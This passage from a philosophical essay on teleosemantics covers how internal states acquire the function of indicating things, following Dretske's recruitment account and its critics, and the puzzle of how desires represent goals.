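# Teleosemantics and goal representation: how a state acquires the function of indicating something, and how it can stand for a goal

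## What needs explaining when an internal state is about something?

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how states inside an organism, such as patterns of brain activity, come to be about things outside it. The name combines "semantics", the study of meaning, with the Greek *télos*, an end or goal. In these theories, a state's meaning depends at least partly on the function of the state or of the mechanisms that make and use it. Roughly, a function is what evolution, learning or a similar process selected something to do. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, credits the philosopher Ruth Millikan with the first full formulation, in a 1984 book, and calls the approach by far the most popular of its kind. Fred Dretske, another early proponent, proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating.

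A woman gets up from the sofa, walks to the kitchen and opens the fridge. She says she did so because she is hungry and there is food in there. She is citing a desire and a belief, both about food behind a closed door in another room. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*, a term that Franz Brentano brought back into use in 1874. It is hard to place among the other facts of nature, because her brain state is inside her skull, yet it is somehow about food in the kitchen and leads her to it.

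### Beliefs, desires and their contents

The *content* of her belief is that there is food in the fridge. The *vehicle* is whatever physical state carries that content, presumably some pattern of neural activity. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan attributes the causal powers that produce behaviour to the vehicle. A physiologist could describe the vehicle completely, including which cells fire and how fast, without mentioning food.

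Whether the belief is true depends on its content as well as on the fridge. If a flatmate has eaten the leftovers, the belief is false because it is about food in the fridge and not, say, about milk on the doorstep. The condition that has to hold for the belief to be true is its *truth condition*. The desire instead has a *satisfaction condition*, which is met when the world becomes the way she wants it, that is, when she eats something. A representation, then, is an internal state that is about something and can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate, satisfied or unsatisfied.

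Beliefs and desires answer to the world in opposite ways. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this with a list of groceries, and Millikan (1995) takes up the illustration in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. If the list is a shopping list and does not match what is in the bag, the fault lies with the bag. If it is an inventory of what somebody has bought, the fault lies with the list. The belief is like the inventory and has *descriptive* content, content about how things are. The desire is like the shopping list, and its content is *directive*: it concerns what is to be done or brought about. (Many authors write "indicative" and "imperative" for the same pair.)

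Millikan defines directive and descriptive representations in terms of function. A directive representation has the function of guiding the mechanisms that use it so that they produce its satisfaction condition. A descriptive representation has a truth condition that must hold for the mechanisms that use it to perform their own functions as designed. For example, her belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help her stay dry, other than by luck, only if there is an umbrella there.

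The two kinds of state also go wrong in different ways. A false belief *misrepresents* the world, but a desire isn't mistaken just because it is unsatisfied. Martínez points out that a defective directive state is like a command nobody should obey or advice nobody should heed. If the leftovers have spoiled, the woman may fully satisfy her desire to eat them and still end up worse off.

Some philosophers think that having a belief about something doesn't require an item in the head. Dispositionalists hold that to believe there is food in the fridge is just to have certain dispositions, perhaps to go there when hungry and to be surprised at finding it empty. The simplest version counts only outward behaviour, so it has trouble with locked-in patients, who have beliefs but cannot act on them. More liberal versions also count dispositions to think and feel, and they are harder to dismiss. But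 as Ryder (2009) notes in *Problems of representation II*, nearly all attempts to explain content in scientific terms assume the *representational theory of mind*, which holds that to believe or want something is to stand in a certain relation to an internal representation with that content.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the theory its most influential form, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sets out. For any organism and any attitude towards a proposition P, there is a mental representation that means that P, and the organism has the attitude if and only if it bears the right computational relation to that representation. Believing is one such relation and desiring is another. Philosophers often picture the mind as having a "belief box" and a "desire box". If a representation meaning *there is food in the fridge* is in the belief box, the woman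 believes that there is food in the fridge. If the same representation is in the desire box, she wants there to be food in the fridge.

The boxes stand for causal roles, not places in the brain, and Fodor took ordinary psychological generalisations as a guide to what those roles are. One such generalisation is that if someone wants P, believes that P will not come about unless Q does, and believes that she can bring about Q, then, other things being equal, she tries to bring about Q. If P is eating and Q is opening the fridge, this explains the walk to the kitchen. Fodor also thought that the boxes contained sentences in an inner language. One can accept the rest of the account without this claim, and Dretske and Millikan are among those who either reject it or leave the matter open.

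The picture could mislead by suggesting that, because the same item can sit in either the belief box or the desire box, an account of how it gets its content as a belief also explains its content as a desire. Ryder describes this as the standard story, on which John's belief that the sun is bright and his hope that it is bright have the same proposition as their content. Millikan disagrees, holding that there is no content apart from attitude and that descriptive and directive states get their content differently. If she is right, an account of belief leaves the content of desire still to be explained. She also thinks one signal can carry both kinds of content at once. A hen's food call to her chicks has the descriptive content that there is food here now and the directive content that they are to come and eat, though the chicks need no separate belief and desire to respond to it.

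### Two questions, and a simple answer that fails

*Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) starts from two questions that the philosopher William Ramsey insisted on separating. The first is what makes a physical state function as a representation at all, and the second is what gives a representation its content.

The first question is what makes an internal state a representation at all. Many cognitive scientists count activity in the brain's visual areas as representing something, but almost none would say the same of a single ion channel or the colour of a neuron. Responding reliably to a condition is not obviously enough. Ramsey argues that we would not say the immune system has the job of representing infections just because it reacts reliably to them. A *detector* may therefore respond to a condition without representing it. Ward reports that other philosophers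 find this dismissal too quick, at least for detectors that belong to a larger cognitive system.

Even when everyone agrees that an internal state is a representation, we still need to explain why it represents one thing and not another. For example, place cells fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Why do they represent places, as most accounts hold, and not days of the week?

A satisfactory answer has to take the form that Fodor (1984) sets out in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*: "R represents S if and only if C", where the condition C contains no words such as "means", "refers" or "believes". Otherwise the account assumes the meaning it is supposed to explain. Explaining content by appeal to a reader breaks this rule, because reading is itself a mental state with content. Such an explanation is adequate for a thermometer, whose column of alcohol represents the temperature because people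 read it that way. But if brain states also got their content from a reader, that reader would need another reader, and so on without end.

Causation looks like a promising candidate for C. It is plainly a natural relation, and unlike resemblance it has a direction, as representation does. A portrait and its sitter resemble each other equally, but only the portrait represents the other. Causation also picks out individuals, since only one of two tigers that look the same may have left a particular set of tracks.

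Suppose that a state means that a cat is present if and only if the presence of a cat is always what causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who has a state that cats usually cause but that a small fox causes on one occasion. We would naturally say that Joan has mistaken the fox for a cat, but the causal theory rules this out. Since a small fox can also cause the state, its content must have been *a cat or a small fox* all along, and on this occasion that content is true. The same reasoning applies to anything else that might cause the state, so the state can never be wrong.

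Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or" in the unwanted content. In Fodor's more compact version, if S causes R, then S is the case. If S is also R's truth condition, then R is true. A theory that makes R's cause its truth condition therefore assigns truth conditions only when those conditions hold.

Counting only reliable causes does not fix the theory, because people can make mistakes reliably, as Cummins (1989) shows in the chapter *Covariance II*. Somebody who cannot tell shrews from mice will go into the "mouse" state whenever a shrew runs past. Shrews are then a reliable cause of that state, so the theory has to include them in the state's content.

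Another repair is to count only what causes the state under ideal conditions, where presumably nobody mistakes a shrew for a mouse. But which conditions are ideal depends on what the state is about, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Ryder observes that it takes good light to recognise a tuba and darkness to recognise a star. Fodor later proposed that shrews cause the "mouse" state only because mice do, while mice would still cause it even if shrews did not. Cummins replies that this holds only if one carefully chooses how each connection is broken. If the look that mice and shrews share stopped triggering the state, neither animal would cause it.

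Even without error, a thought can have causes that it is not about. For example, thinking of a bone may make someone think of a dog. That person has not mistaken a bone for a dog, but on a causal theory the thought of a bone is still part of the content of the dog thought.

### Functions and malfunctions

It would help to find a fact about Joan's state that favours cats over foxes and still holds when a fox triggers the state. Facts about functions seem to be of this kind. For example, a heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Both effects are useful, since doctors listen to the noise, but the heart's function is to pump. When a heart stops pumping, biologists say that it is malfunctioning, not that its function has changed.

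On an *etiological* theory, which explains function by causal origins, an item's function is the effect for which past selection favoured it or earlier items of its type. Hearts are here today because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners to survive and reproduce, not because earlier hearts made a noise. The requirement of selection matters, as a problem with an early formula by the philosopher Larry Wright shows. Wright required only that the item be there because of what it does, and that this effect result from its being there. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a counterexample that Wright came to concede. A man grips a live pole, and the current stops him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets the current through, so the formula absurdly implies that this is the grip's function.

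The history that gives a state its function can be recent. An emu's vestigial wings descend from limbs that natural selection shaped for flight, but flight is no longer their function, so some versions of the theory count only recent selection. Functions can also arise without biological evolution. Dretske appealed to functions that a state acquires when it is recruited through learning, and Millikan's theory allows for cultural selection. This matters for a belief about a fridge, since no ancestor was selected for having such a belief.

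A *causal-role* function, by contrast, is some part of what an item is actually disposed to do. Suppose that damage has left Joe's pineal gland unable to secrete melatonin. On the etiological theory, secreting melatonin is still the gland's function, because earlier pineal glands were selected for doing so, and Joe's gland is failing to perform it. On the causal-role theory, the gland lost that function when it lost the disposition, so not secreting melatonin is no failure. This is the disjunction problem again, because the standard for what the gland should do changes to match what it does.

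Not everyone thinks this is a reason to prefer a historical account. Cummins is the best-known defender of the view that a part's function is its contribution to some complex activity of the system it belongs to. Some philosophers who favor this kind of account deny that biology needs a notion of malfunction, while others define abnormal functioning as statistically unusual functioning. Cases like Millikan's eyeblink example are a problem for the statistical definition. The eyeblink reflex goes off whenever something comes too near the eye, and it may do so uselessly many times for each time it keeps out a bit of grit. Keeping things out is still its function, because those few successes are why the reflex exists.

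Applied to Joan, the idea is that her "cat" state has a job to do with cats, which it acquired in a history where its connection with cats was what paid. The fox can set the state off, but it cannot rewrite that history. So the state keeps its content and Joan is wrong, as she should be. Nothing in her need be damaged. Like the eyeblink, a state can fail to do its job because the circumstances are unhelpful. (Whether the history really picks out cats, and not cat-shaped things or a certain pattern of light on the retina, is a further and harder matter.)

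Philosophers often call functions and contents "normative". By this, most defenders of teleosemantics mean only that there is a difference between performing and failing to perform. The norm is descriptive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, a statement of function implies nothing about what ought to happen unless one adds further premises. For example, parts of the bacterium that causes cholera have functions, but this gives nobody an obligation to help the bacterium carry them out. Similarly, we can identify the outcome that a desire is directed at without recommending that outcome.

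### The trouble with goals

Philosophers have tested these ideas mostly on descriptive states. Ward remarks that the stock examples are strikingly alike: fly detectors in frogs, edge detectors in the visual system, and place cells. All concern something in the animal's surroundings. Schulte (2019) similarly complains in *Naturalizing the content of desire* that debates about where content comes from have largely neglected desires.

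The neglect matters because a desire poses a problem that a belief does not. The food in the fridge exists, and light from it has very likely reached the woman's eyes and helped cause her belief. But she wants to eat it, and while she is crossing the kitchen she has not yet eaten, so the eating cannot cause the state that represents it. Fodor made the underlying point when he compared causation with resemblance. A picture can resemble something merely possible, such as a unicorn, but no symbol can be caused by such a thing. He was writing about false beliefs, but the point applies at least as well to desires.

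Roderick Chisholm raised an older and more general version of the worry. A physical relation can hold only between things that exist. If Andrew kisses Kate, both of them must exist. But Billy can love Santa and hunt for unicorns, even though neither Santa nor unicorns exist.

The appeal to history explains mistaken beliefs well enough. There is no cat in front of Joan now, but cats were present when the state occurred on the earlier occasions that gave it its function. With a desire, the outcome comes later even when everything goes well. Eating follows the desire to eat and happens partly because of it, and by then the desire has usually lapsed. So even in past successes, the outcome was not yet there for the state to respond to. This matters for Dretske's theory because, in his strict sense, a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds.

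A natural approach is to explain a desire's content by its effects instead of its causes, so that the content is whatever the desire has the function of producing. Schulte reports that most naturalists seem to assume some version of this will turn out to be correct, and argues that the assumption is unjustified. Millikan, whose account of directive states is of this general type, writes that an overwhelming majority of our desires may never be satisfied, and that some could not be, such as the desire to square the circle. She sees no objection in this, since an item can have a function that it is unlikely to perform. But no desire to square the circle has ever brought about a squared circle, so its content cannot simply be the effect that earlier desires of the same kind had.

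## How does a state acquire the function of indicating something?

Dretske developed his answer in three books and a paper published between 1981 and 1995. He started with indication, which requires neither functions nor minds. Smoke indicates fire, for example, and the rings in a tree trunk indicate how vigorously the tree grew each year. His later work explains how some internal states acquire the function of indicating something, and so can fail to perform it.

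### Indication

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the definition from the 1981 book, where he still wrote of "carrying information" and not of "indicating". A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. For example, a chess player who learns that a knight is not on one square also learns that it is on another only if she already knows that other pieces occupy the remaining squares. But knowledge is itself a state with content, so a theory of content cannot take k for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the version that Dretske's later theory needs. An event of type R indicates that a condition F obtains if and only if F obtains and the probability of F given R is one, as long as certain background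 conditions hold.

Dretske gave three arguments for setting the probability at one. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a bird is red (probability 0.91) and the information that it is female (also 0.91) without carrying the information that it is a red female, since the probability of both could be as low as 0.82. Second, Dretske thought that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C must carry the information that A, just as a photocopy of a photocopy still shows the original page. But with a probability of 0.91 at each step, the probability across two steps could fall to about 0.83, even though each step meets the 0.9 threshold. Third, he tied information to knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, and Dretske saw no reason to say that she has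 the information that it is red.

Dretske argued that a voltmeter reading can give a voltage a probability of one even though the meter's spring might break. He said that we always measure reliability against conditions that we treat as fixed, which he called *channel conditions*, and the soundness of the spring is one of them. He compared this to calling a refrigerator empty when it still has air molecules in it, because they are not the kind of thing that counts. He admitted that the choice of which conditions to treat as fixed is partly pragmatic.

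The connection must also be lawful. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if both are at 72°F, because it would give the same reading if the other room were colder.

Indication differs from belief in two ways. First, one signal indicates many things at once. The sound of a doorbell, for example, indicates both that the bell is ringing and that someone is pressing the button. Second, indication is never false, so smoke does not indicate fire if there is no fire.

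### From indicating to having the job of indicating

Dretske's 1981 book already offered a way to account for error. Blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place because such ink is there to carry that information. It still means this when a mapmaker mistakenly prints it where there is dry land. Dretske proposed that neural states get a similar role when someone learns a concept. For example, a child looks at birds and other animals while an adult corrects her, and she develops a type of internal state that responds to the information that something is a bird. If she later sees an airplane and says "bird", a state of that type has occurred without the information it was developed to carry, so she has a false belief.

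Fodor objected that this brings back the disjunction problem, because an airplane flying past during the lessons would presumably have triggered the same state. In a 1986 paper, Dretske defined a representation as a state that has the function of indicating something, whether or not it performs that function. But one history of selection seems to fit several such functions, as in his example of a bacterium that steers by tiny internal magnets. He therefore added that a creature has representations with determinate content only if it can learn new ways of detecting the same condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this appears to exclude states that innate sensory systems produce. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped the learning condition as a general requirement, but he still thought that only learning could produce content that explains behaviour.

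### Recruitment

The process that does this in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is recruitment. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets:

1. Before any training, a red pellet in view (call this condition F) puts the bird's visual system into a certain state, C. At this point C has no particular influence on pecking.
2. While exploring, the bird sometimes pecks at what is in front of it and eats it (call this movement M). When F holds, the bird gets a palatable meal.
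3. These rewards strengthen the link between C and M, until C regularly causes pecking. They do so because C goes with red pellets. A state that came and went regardless of pellets would not have gained the same control.
4. C now has the function of indicating red pellets, so it represents that a red pellet is there. If something else brings C about, the bird pecks anyway and C misrepresents.

Nobody assigns C its function in this story. Dretske holds that C acquires a genuine meaning at the moment when the fact that it indicates F begins to explain what C does. He also counts C as a belief, or at least a primitive one. Here he follows Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong, who thought of beliefs as maps by which we steer. (The story also needs the bird to want something, and Dretske explains that separately, by the animal's disposition to let certain outcomes strengthen such links.)

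The link must form *because* of what C indicates. If a surgeon picked C at random from the states of the bird's brain and connected it to the muscles for pecking, the bird would peck at red pellets just as reliably. But C would not have the function of indicating them, because what it indicates would have played no part in how it came to control pecking.

### Two ways of asking why

Dretske wanted to show that reasons can still explain behaviour even after neuroscience has traced every muscle contraction to its cause. When the woman from the sofa walks to the kitchen, nerve impulses move her legs, and her belief about the fridge can seem to add nothing to the explanation. Dretske starts by distinguishing behaviour from mere movement. If an experimenter lifts a rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat has done nothing. The rat does something only when a state inside it causes the movement. Dretske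 therefore identifies behaviour with the whole process of an internal state C causing a movement M. We can then ask why this process began, or why C causes M rather than something else.

These questions call for different kinds of cause. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, illustrates them with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the *triggering cause* of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are the *structuring causes*, because they explain why moving the mouse has that effect. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, describe a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm afternoon. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and the motor starts. Someone could know every physical detail of this and still wonder why anybody would connect a thermostat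 to a garage door. It might be to cool the house, to let the dog out, or to play a joke.

In the bird's case, today's pellet triggers the peck through C. The structuring cause occurred during training, when C became linked to pecking because it correlated with pellets. Both explanations can be true because they explain different things. The second includes a relation between C and the world outside the bird, which a description of the bird's neurons would leave out. The effects of eating linked C to pecking, whereas a person with beliefs and goals wired the thermostat, so the explanation of the thermostat's wiring presupposes content.

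### Evolved functions and learned ones

In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske extended the theory to cover abilities that come before training, such as the bird's sight. He distinguished systemic functions, which a sensory system has from evolution, from acquired functions, which its states gain through learning. Systemic functions fix the content of experiences, and acquired functions fix the content of beliefs. The same principle applies to both. *Dretske on naturalizing the mind*, a summary of the book, gives the example that if a state is supposed to indicate that it is dark, its content is that it is dark.

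A trained bird and an untrained one may therefore have the same visual experience of a red pellet, thanks to the eyes and brains they inherited, while only the trained bird takes it to be something to eat. Dretske had drawn a similar line in his 1983 summary, in which he, his young daughter and his dog all look at a daisy. They can all see it, but he sees it as a daisy and she sees it simply as a flower. (He declined to guess about the dog.)

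### Recruitment in numbers

A small calculation shows how much the learning process requires of C. Suppose that a red pellet is in view on half of the trials, so P(F) = 0.5. C occurs on 90% of the trials with a pellet and on 10% of the others. A peck earns +1 if there is a pellet and −1 if there is something bitter instead. Then

P(C) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

P(F | C) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9

average reward for pecking when C occurs = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

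Another state, D, also occurs on half of the trials but is not correlated with pellets, so pecking when D occurs earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average.

Suppose also that each link has a strength w, which starts at zero. After every peck, w moves a tenth of the way towards the reward r that the peck has just earned:

w ← w + 0.1 (r − w).

After n pecks, the average strength of the link from C is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). It is about 0.52 after ten pecks and 0.70 after twenty, and it approaches 0.8 as n grows. The average strength of the link from D stays at zero. If stronger links make pecking more likely, C, but not D, comes to control pecking.

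By Dretske's strict definition, C never indicated F, even though this case looks exactly like recruitment. The definition requires the probability of a pellet, given C, to be one, and it was 0.9. C therefore did not indicate a pellet even on the trials when one was there. If C did not indicate pellets, it cannot have gained control of pecking because it indicated them, so it does not have the function of indicating them.

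Dretske could appeal to channel conditions here. Suppose that in good light C occurs when and only when there is a pellet, and that in bad light it occurs half the time whether or not there is one. If the light is bad on a fifth of the trials, C will occur on 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of the trials with a pellet and on 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the others, which are the figures above. If good light is a channel condition, then C does indicate pellets, and all the errors occur when that condition fails.

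This works for one version of the case. In another version, the light is always good but the bird's nerve cells are noisy, so C sometimes occurs for no reason that anyone could specify in advance. The figures and rewards are the same, and the link grows at the same rate. Strict indication therefore makes no difference to the learning that is supposed to depend on it, because the link grows stronger as long as the correlation is good enough to bring a net reward.

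How good it has to be depends on the stakes. Let a correct peck earn a and a mistaken one cost b, and let p be the probability of F given C. Pecking when C occurs pays on average if pa > (1 − p)b, that is, if

p > b / (a + b).

If the benefit of a pellet equals the harm of a mistake, p must exceed 0.5. If the benefit were nine times the harm, p would only need to exceed 0.1. A state could then gain control over behaviour and still be wrong most of the time, provided that F is even less likely when C is absent, so that waiting for C is better than acting without it.

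The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two of Dretske's critics, Millikan and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, for a similar argument that a state can represent a condition even if its occurrence never guaranteed that condition. On Millikan's theory, the two only need to have occurred together often enough to benefit the systems using the state. Godfrey-Smith concluded that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation and function fails, although he thought the failure pointed towards a better theory. Millikan goes further and denies that indicating, in Dretske's sense, could be the function of anything. Her denial is understandable if a function is something that an item does, because C can make the bird peck but can't determine whether there is a pellet in front of the bird.

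I think the obvious repair is to keep recruitment and weaken "indicates" to something like "makes more probable". Butlin already states Dretske's conditions in terms of correlation. Dretske's three arguments do not rule this out, because they concern what someone can know from a signal, and a bird can benefit from a correlation that would not give it knowledge. But the weaker definition adds candidates for what C represents, because C makes many conditions more probable, including some that it tracks better than it tracks pellets, such as a small red patch on the retina.

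### What happens in conditioning

Recruitment is also a claim about nervous systems, and Lockery and Stich checked it against the neurobiology of their day. They found good evidence that suitable states exist. Recordings from the brain's sensory areas had shown cells whose activity varies with particular stimuli, and researchers could produce twitches, scratches and blinks by stimulating particular places in the brain and spinal cord.

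The bird is trained by operant conditioning, in which the reward depends on what the animal does. In 1989, little was known about how this works in cells. More was known about classical conditioning, in which the reinforcer follows a stimulus whatever the animal does, as when Pavlov rang a bell and then gave a dog meat powder. Lockery and Stich argue that the difference doesn't matter for Dretske's purposes, because in both cases many internal states could have gained control of the movement, and the one that did correlates with the stimulus that predicts reinforcement.

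Their main example is *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. The siphon's sensory neurons connect directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. A shock to the tail produces a much stronger withdrawal. When experimenters paired activity in one siphon neuron with tail shocks, that neuron came to produce a larger gill response, while an unpaired siphon neuron did not. Later work located the change at the synapse between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron. Each sensory neuron responds to touch on its own region of the siphon, so the connection that strengthened was the one from the neuron whose stimulus had been paired with the shock.

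Dretske's thermostat has no connection to the furnace until somebody installs a wire, whereas in *Aplysia* the connections already exist and learning strengthens some of them. Lockery and Stich rightly treat this difference as harmless, because the theory has to explain why this state rather than another gained control, and it doesn't matter to that explanation whether the connection was new.

They are less satisfied with the contents the theory assigns. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever only when a light is on, and even then only for some presses. They argue that, by Dretske's reasoning, the rat's internal state should represent only the flashes when food was available, because only those flashes contributed to the learning. But the rat has surely learned about the light, which is why it keeps pressing during the unrewarded flashes.

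Dretske's strict definition helps him with this case. A state that occurs on every flash guarantees that the light is present but not that food is available, so it never strictly indicated a rewarded flash and cannot have the function of doing so. Lockery and Stich get the narrower content because they treat indication as strong correlation. The strict definition does worse with another of their examples, which Dretske himself had used. Monarch butterflies taste foul, and birds that have eaten some learn to avoid them. The birds also avoid viceroys, which are harmless butterflies that look like monarchs. If a bird lives among both and cannot tell them apart, its state guarantees only that a monarch or a viceroy is present. The theory then cannot count avoiding a viceroy as a mistake, even though functions were meant to allow for such errors.

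Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's account is useful for explaining animal behaviour but is a poor model of human belief. Their most telling example is a man who believes that the gem in his wife's ring is a diamond, although he does not know how to tell a diamond from a fake. He has presumably never had an internal state that occurred with diamonds but not with good imitations, so learning had no such state to recruit. A defender could reply that content originates in recruited states and that language and inference extend it. That is reasonable, but explaining most human beliefs would then require a further theory, which Dretske's account of recruitment does not supply.

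### Blurred indicators and unclear jobs

In *Building Belief*, part of a symposium on Dretske's book, Stich (1990) raised a problem for Dretske's view that indication can hold locally. On that view, a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in Dretske's neighbourhood, though it might not in a place where animals often lean on the button. Stich imagines a species of bird that lives throughout a region. At one end there are monarchs but no viceroys, so a bird's internal state indicates monarchs. At the other end both are common, and the state indicates only that a monarch or a viceroy is present. Viceroys become gradually more common in between, and Stich can find no principled place where one kind of indication gives way to the other. It is therefore unclear whether a bird in the middle of the region makes a mistake when it avoids a rare viceroy.

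The weaker notion of indication partly eases this problem. As viceroys become more common, the probability of a monarch given the bird's state falls smoothly, so there need not be a sudden switch. There may still be no definite answer about what the state represents in the middle of the range. But most biological categories have blurred edges, and some blurring could be acceptable in a theory of content too. It would be more worrying if ordinary cases were equally unclear, and Stich thinks they may be.

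Stich describes a rat's cage in which the experimenter closes a switch that turns on a light and closes a second switch, which connects the lever to the food dispenser. After training, the rat has a state that occurs when the light is on. That state also indicates that the power grid is working, that the second switch is closed, and that pressing the lever will produce food. Stich is willing to exclude the power grid, but says his intuitions about functions don't settle which of the remaining conditions the state has the function of indicating. He also complains that Dretske never analyses the notion of function. The same problem arises outside the laboratory, in Stich's example of a dog that hides in the basement when it hears its owner fumbling with the lock. The dog's state might have the function of indicating the sound, or that the owner is drunk, or that a beating is coming.

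*Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (1996), a master's thesis, argues that a general analysis of functions answers the charge. An etiological analysis does rule out some of the candidates, including the grid. The grid was working on the dark trials as well as the lit ones, and pressing the lever in the dark earned nothing, so a state that tracked only the grid would not have indicated when to press. The grid therefore made no difference to which state training selected. But the light, the second switch and the availability of food came and went together on every training trial, so the record of those trials provides no basis for distinguishing them.

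### Why learning?

Butlin reports an objection that Daniel Dennett made in 1991. If a state can control behaviour because of what it indicates, why should it matter whether learning, evolution or a designer arranged this? One reply, which Butlin calls simple but unsatisfying, is that without the requirement of learning, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Each has an internal state that correlates with something outside and causes an output, but it isn't appealing to say that thought governs what either of them does. The requirement therefore gives welcome verdicts, but this doesn't explain why they are correct. Butlin adds that agents should perhaps be autonomous, meaning somewhat independent of the information that went into their initial form, and grants that more needs to be said.

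Dretske held that natural selection explains why a population contains animals of a certain kind, but not why any one of them is as it is. If a school admits only children who can read, its first class will be full of readers, but the admissions policy doesn't explain why any one of them can read. Likewise, selection may have left only those moths in which a certain state of the ear causes a dive away from bats. A particular moth dives because of the genes that built it, and what its ancestors' ear states indicated doesn't explain why its own ear state causes the dive. With learning, the individual's own past creates the link between the state and the behavior. On this view, an evolved state can still represent something, but its content doesn't explain what the individual does.

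The argument depends on a disputed view of evolution. Karen Neander, another proponent of teleosemantics, has replied that selection over many generations changes which combinations of genes are likely to arise, and so helps to explain why later individuals are as they are. *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith 2018) describes Dennett's "tower" of creatures, in which "Darwinian" creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection, while "Skinnerian" creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Dennett treats evolution and learning as ways of generating and testing variants on different scales. If he is right, it is hard to see why learning would produce content that explains behaviour but evolution would not. Dretske, who held that such content requires learning, concluded in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because nothing artificial could be a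 product of learning.

### Does the content do any causing?

Dretske required learning so that content could explain behaviour. He knew that content could easily turn out to explain nothing. In a 1990 remark quoted in *It Is What You Think*, he gives the example of a brick that breaks a window. The brick may have been made in Hoboken, but this has nothing to do with why the window broke. In the same way, a belief about pellets might cause a movement purely through its physical properties, and the fact that it is about pellets would be as irrelevant as where the brick was made.

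Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, argues that recruitment does not remove the danger. One of his objections is that behaviour is flexible. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. But C gets its content when it comes to cause one kind of movement, M. If C later causes some other movement, the rewards that once linked it to M do not explain why. Dretske could say that learning recruits C for a flexible role in combination with other states. Ludwig replies that reinforcement is then no longer a good model of recruitment, because a reward depends on the movement just made and not on everything C might do in combination with other states.

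His deeper objection is that C acquires the function of indicating pellets too late for the function to explain why C came to cause pecking. C acquires the function only when it comes to cause pecking because it indicated pellets. The explanation is the earlier correlation between C and pellets, at a time when C did not yet represent anything. Dretske also cannot simply equate C's content with that earlier correlation, because almost anything that has existed for a while has indicated something in the past, so almost everything would then have content.

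When Ludwig presented an earlier version of the paper in 1991, Dretske replied that content is still relevant to the explanation because it points to the features that did the causing. Saying that C represents pellets implies that C once indicated them and gained control because it did. Ludwig finds this implausible, and wonders why we would mention content if we could mention the past indicating directly.

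Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, agree that facts about information are better candidates for structuring causes than facts about meaning. But they argue that the real causes are instead the particular occasions on which C and F occurred together.

The numbers above support this claim. If the bird pecks ten times when D occurs, and D has no correlation with pellets, the chance that at least eight of those pecks earn a reward is 56/1024, or about one in eighteen. A bird with many such states will probably have a few that do this well by luck, and learning will strengthen their links in the same way. Those states indicate nothing, and their links grow only because the states happened to coincide with pellets. The correlation between C and pellets still explains why C kept coinciding with pellets over many trials, when a lucky state's run would soon have ended.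 But it explains the growth of C's link only through those individual coincidences.

Content does not explain why the link lasts either, even though C has its function by that stage and the problem of timing no longer arises. Suppose somebody replaces the supply so that pellets are no more likely when C occurs than when it does not, and pecking on C now earns nothing on average. After ten more pecks, the strength of the link will fall from 0.8 to about 0.28. The training that gave C its function has not changed, so the continuing correlation, rather than the function alone, was holding the link in place.

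This leaves roughly Dretske's reply to Ludwig. When we say that the bird pecked because it took the thing in front of it for a red pellet, we name the condition whose connection with C made the bird one that pecks. This explanation is useful because a complete description of the bird's present neurons would leave that out. But it doesn't establish what Dretske set out to show, that the content itself affects what the bird does.

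## Which of the things it correlates with does the state represent?

Some marine bacteria die in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which turn them like compass needles. In the northern hemisphere the earth's magnetic field slopes down towards the north, so a bacterium that follows it north ends up in sediment with very little oxygen. But a bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacterium up into oxygen-rich water, where it dies.

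In his 1986 paper, Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seems to be one. Whether it is a mistake depends on what the magnetosomes have the function of indicating. If their function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-poor water, the bacterium misrepresents. If it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the bacterium is right, because the bar magnet has changed that field. A third candidate is the direction of the earth's magnetic north. A bacterium near the bar magnet is wrong about that too, but if somebody moved it to the southern hemisphere, where the field slopes upwards towards the north, it would swim up into the oxygen while being right about north.

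The bacterium's ancestors survived because their magnets followed the local field, which was nearly always the earth's field and so led them down to oxygen-poor sediment. All three descriptions of the function fit this history. Because of this *functional indeterminacy*, Dretske concluded that his theory, as stated so far, could not treat the bacterium as a clear case of error.

### Near causes and shared properties

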